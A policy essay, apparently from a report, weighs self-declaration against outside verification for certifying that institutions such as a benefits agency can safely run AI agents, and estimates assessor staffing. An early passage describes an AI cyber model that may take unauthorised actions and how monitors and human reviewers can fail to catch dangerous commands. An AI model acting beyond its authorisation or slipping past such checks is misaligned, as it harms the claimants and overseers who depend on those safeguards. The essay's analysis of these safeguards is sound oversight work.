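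According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an applicant describes its organisation, cybersecurity capabilities and intended work. An outside service, Persona, then verifies the business before OpenAI does its own checks of eligibility and suitability. Organisations with Red access must use single sign-on, which lets them control staff logins centrally. A more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval and by default accepts requests through OpenAI's programming interface only from listed internet addresses. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* quotes OpenAI as saying it also relies on monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations.

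These checks mostly establish who the customer is, what it intends to do and whether its accounts are secure. They are a sensible defence against criminals. The onboarding guide also tells customers to name a human reviewer before their first task and keep people involved in important decisions, but it describes no test of whether the reviewer can recognise a bad action or stop the model. The suitability checks may go further than the guide describes.

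OpenAI identifies a second danger, that the model itself takes actions nobody authorised. OpenAI relies on training and automatic monitoring to prevent this. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the user, whose judgement OpenAI has not necessarily tested, may have to review the action before the task continues. In Anthropic's experiment on permission requests, testers rejected fewer than one dangerous command in seven.

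OpenAI also has commercial reasons to approve customers, since applicants it rejects may go to a rival. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had complained of frequent refusals from the leading models, and TechRadar reports that OpenAI now lets partner companies build its cyber models into products for their own clients. But a reputation for careless screening would hurt the company too, and it has withheld Astra's reduced refusals from most Blue users, which suggests that sales are not its only concern.

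Unlike the other four parties, a seller can see how customers use the model and can cut off access within minutes. But a seller's screening would be a weak safeguard in the benefits agency's case, because an agency that failed it could buy an ordinary claims agent from a less strict seller.

### The argument for self-declaration

Supporters of self-declaration argue that an institution knows its own work and will answer for the results, so it should assess itself, sign the statement and face penalties if the statement is false. Spot checks would deter false statements, and the money saved on assessors could pay for reviewers. The US defence department made a similar argument, citing cost and lost suppliers, when it suspended outside certification of its contractors. EU lawmakers softened the duty on AI literacy partly to reduce the burden on small companies.

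Outsiders can still help under this view. Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents large AI developers, describes how outside assessors can test a developer's conclusions by a different method, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. The developer decides which mix it needs. A benefits agency could similarly hire an examiner to plant errors while remaining responsible for the verdict.

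Self-declaration also suits technology that changes quickly. If a vendor replaces a model, the agency can start a new test the next day, whereas an outside assessor may not be available for months.

The difficulty is deterrence. If an authority checks 5% of institutions at random each year, the chance that it visits a given institution at least once in three years is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

If an agency saves €60,000 by overstating its readiness, the penalty would have to exceed €420,000 to remove the expected gain, even if every visit exposed the false statement. A public agency would pay that fine out of public money. Revoking the agent's permission to change payments would be a better penalty, because it falls on the project and protects claimants. Neither penalty would correct an honest overestimate.

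### The argument for outside verification

Supporters of outside verification answer that people who benefit from a favorable assessment should not carry it out. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from the advocacy group Fathom, compares AI today with company accounts before the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934, when investors had no standard way to verify what companies claimed. Shared accounting standards, licensed accountants and an oversight board came later. Fathom hopes for a similar system in AI.

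The comparison also shows that audits can fail. Enron had outside auditors when it collapsed in 2001, and some of the controls that Fathom admires were created in response to earlier audit failures.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessors bring fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise than purely internal reviews. It also says that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain very hard to build. A seeded-error test avoids some of this difficulty, at least for the kinds of error planted, because the examiner knows which answers are wrong.

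Some of the strongest supporters sell assessments. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, writes of a "giant loophole" in the White House's AI deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. She discloses that her firm offers the kind of service she discusses (Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*). Her question is still a good one. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small and can become dependent on the AI companies whose products they evaluate.

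California has begun to build a supply of recognised assessors. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney describes SB 813, a state law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, as a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations". According to a California State Assembly analysis, these organizations audit an AI system or model against state law or an advanced safety standard. Nobody has to commission an audit, and a benefits office that did would learn about its agent but not its reviewers. Fathom was the source of the bill, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026).

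### How many assessors a scheme would need

Suppose a country has 5,000 institutions that use agents, and each needs 20 assessor-days every three years. If an assessor can spend 180 days a year on assessments, the country needs

5,000 × 20 ÷ (3 × 180) ≈ 185 assessors.

That number is manageable, and far below the thousands that the defence programme needed. But all the inputs are assumptions, and some small changes to the scheme would change the number a lot.

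| Scheme | Assessor-days a year | Assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Full assessment every three years | 33,333 | 185 |
| The same, with every first assessment due in one year | 100,000 | 556 |
| Full assessment every three years and two three-day retests a year | 63,333 | 352 |
| Self-declaration, with full spot checks of 5% a year | 5,000 | 28 |
| Full assessment and retests for 1,000 institutions, spot checks for the other 4,000 | 16,667 | 93 |

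Retesting after events such as a model update would nearly double the number of assessors needed. The estimate also assumes one agent per institution. If each institution had six agents and the assessor tested them all, which would take 80 days instead of 20, the country would need about 740 assessors.

Qualified assessors may be hard to find. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes existing AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. With 120 assessors instead of 185, the scheme could complete only 1,080 of the about 1,667 assessments due each year, so the backlog would grow by nearly 590 a year. Officials would face pressure to grant waivers or shorten the visits.

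### Delay and small institutions

Delay harms claimants as well as the agency. If a good agent would halve the time people wait for a first payment, waiting six months for a certificate means six more months of slow payments. A scheme could reduce this harm by letting agencies use the wait to run a trial, like the banks' period of prior use, with officers deciding every case.

Certification is harder for small institutions because an office with two reviewers must plant as many errors as an office with twenty to show the same catch rate. The test for a 95% catch rate takes the benefits agency's six reviewers about 13 working days and would take two reviewers about 39. A 20-day assessment at €1,000 a day would also cost a small office €20,000. Over three years, that is about €6,700 a year, or a sixth of the salary of a reviewer who earns €40,000.

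Several counties could share a review team and one on-call technician. An assessor would test the shared service once, then visit each county briefly to check that it had connected its payment system properly and knew whom to call. The counties would save most of the cost and probably get better weekend cover. But if the technician slept through a call, agents could be left running in all of the counties at once.

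An office too small even for this could limit its agent to reading claims and drafting letters for staff to approve. Exempting small offices altogether would be unfair to their claimants, who lose as much from a wrong reduction as claimants in a city.

### Paper compliance and certificates as a defence

Outside assessment can still become a paperwork exercise. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A readiness rule could fail in the same way if it applied only to agents that decide claims "without human involvement", because an agency could escape it by having an officer click to approve each decision.

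An accurate finding is also useless if nobody acts on it. Observer describes the case of Barings, the British bank that collapsed in 1995 after a trader, Nick Leeson, concealed losses of about £827 million. Leeson controlled the office that recorded his trades. Internal auditors had reported this weakness the year before, but managers did not deal with it promptly. Barings had nobody who could stop the trading until managers had fixed the problem.

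If someone is harmed, the agency's lawyers may present the certificate as proof that the agency took reasonable care. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the US government's NTIA, discusses safe harbours, which protect organisations from some liability if they meet set conditions, and notes that companies facing lawsuits can benefit from clearer information about defensible processes. A safe harbour would give institutions a strong reason to get certified. But it would also shift the cost of some mistakes from the agency to the people it underpaid, who had no say in choosing the assessor. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns more generally that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

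A certificate could help claimants too, if it is public and specific. Suppose it limits the agent to 100 reductions a day and requires two officers to approve each one, but the records show 400 in one day, each approved by one officer. The claimants' lawyer can then show which conditions the agency broke. A law could let the agency cite its certificate in its defence only if it had kept to the conditions and reported every change that should have reopened the approval. Even then, the agency should repay the claimants in full, because repaying money they were owed is not a punishment. Any protection should apply only to extra penalties.

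### Choosing between the two

The choice between self-declaration and outside verification can differ from agent to agent. Outside verification is worth its cost where an agent can take away money, care or legal rights, where people cannot easily go elsewhere, and where mistakes may go unnoticed for months. The benefits agency's payment agent meets all three conditions. Even if the agency's managers are honest, the people who would be harmed by a mistake have no way to check its claims.

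For the reminder agent, a signed declaration and an occasional spot check should be enough. The worst likely result is a missed appointment, and claimants would soon complain. Sending an assessor for 20 days would take time that could be spent testing a payment agent elsewhere.

The last row of the table of assessors shows the staffing for this division. The arrangement needs 93 people, half as many as full assessment for everyone, and still allows retests at the 1,000 institutions where errors would do most harm. An institution could move into that group whenever it gave an agent new permissions. The public authority that keeps the list should decide which institutions belong in the group by what an agent's account can do in the payment system, because an agency can more easily pass its agent off as a mere assistant than disguise what the account can change.
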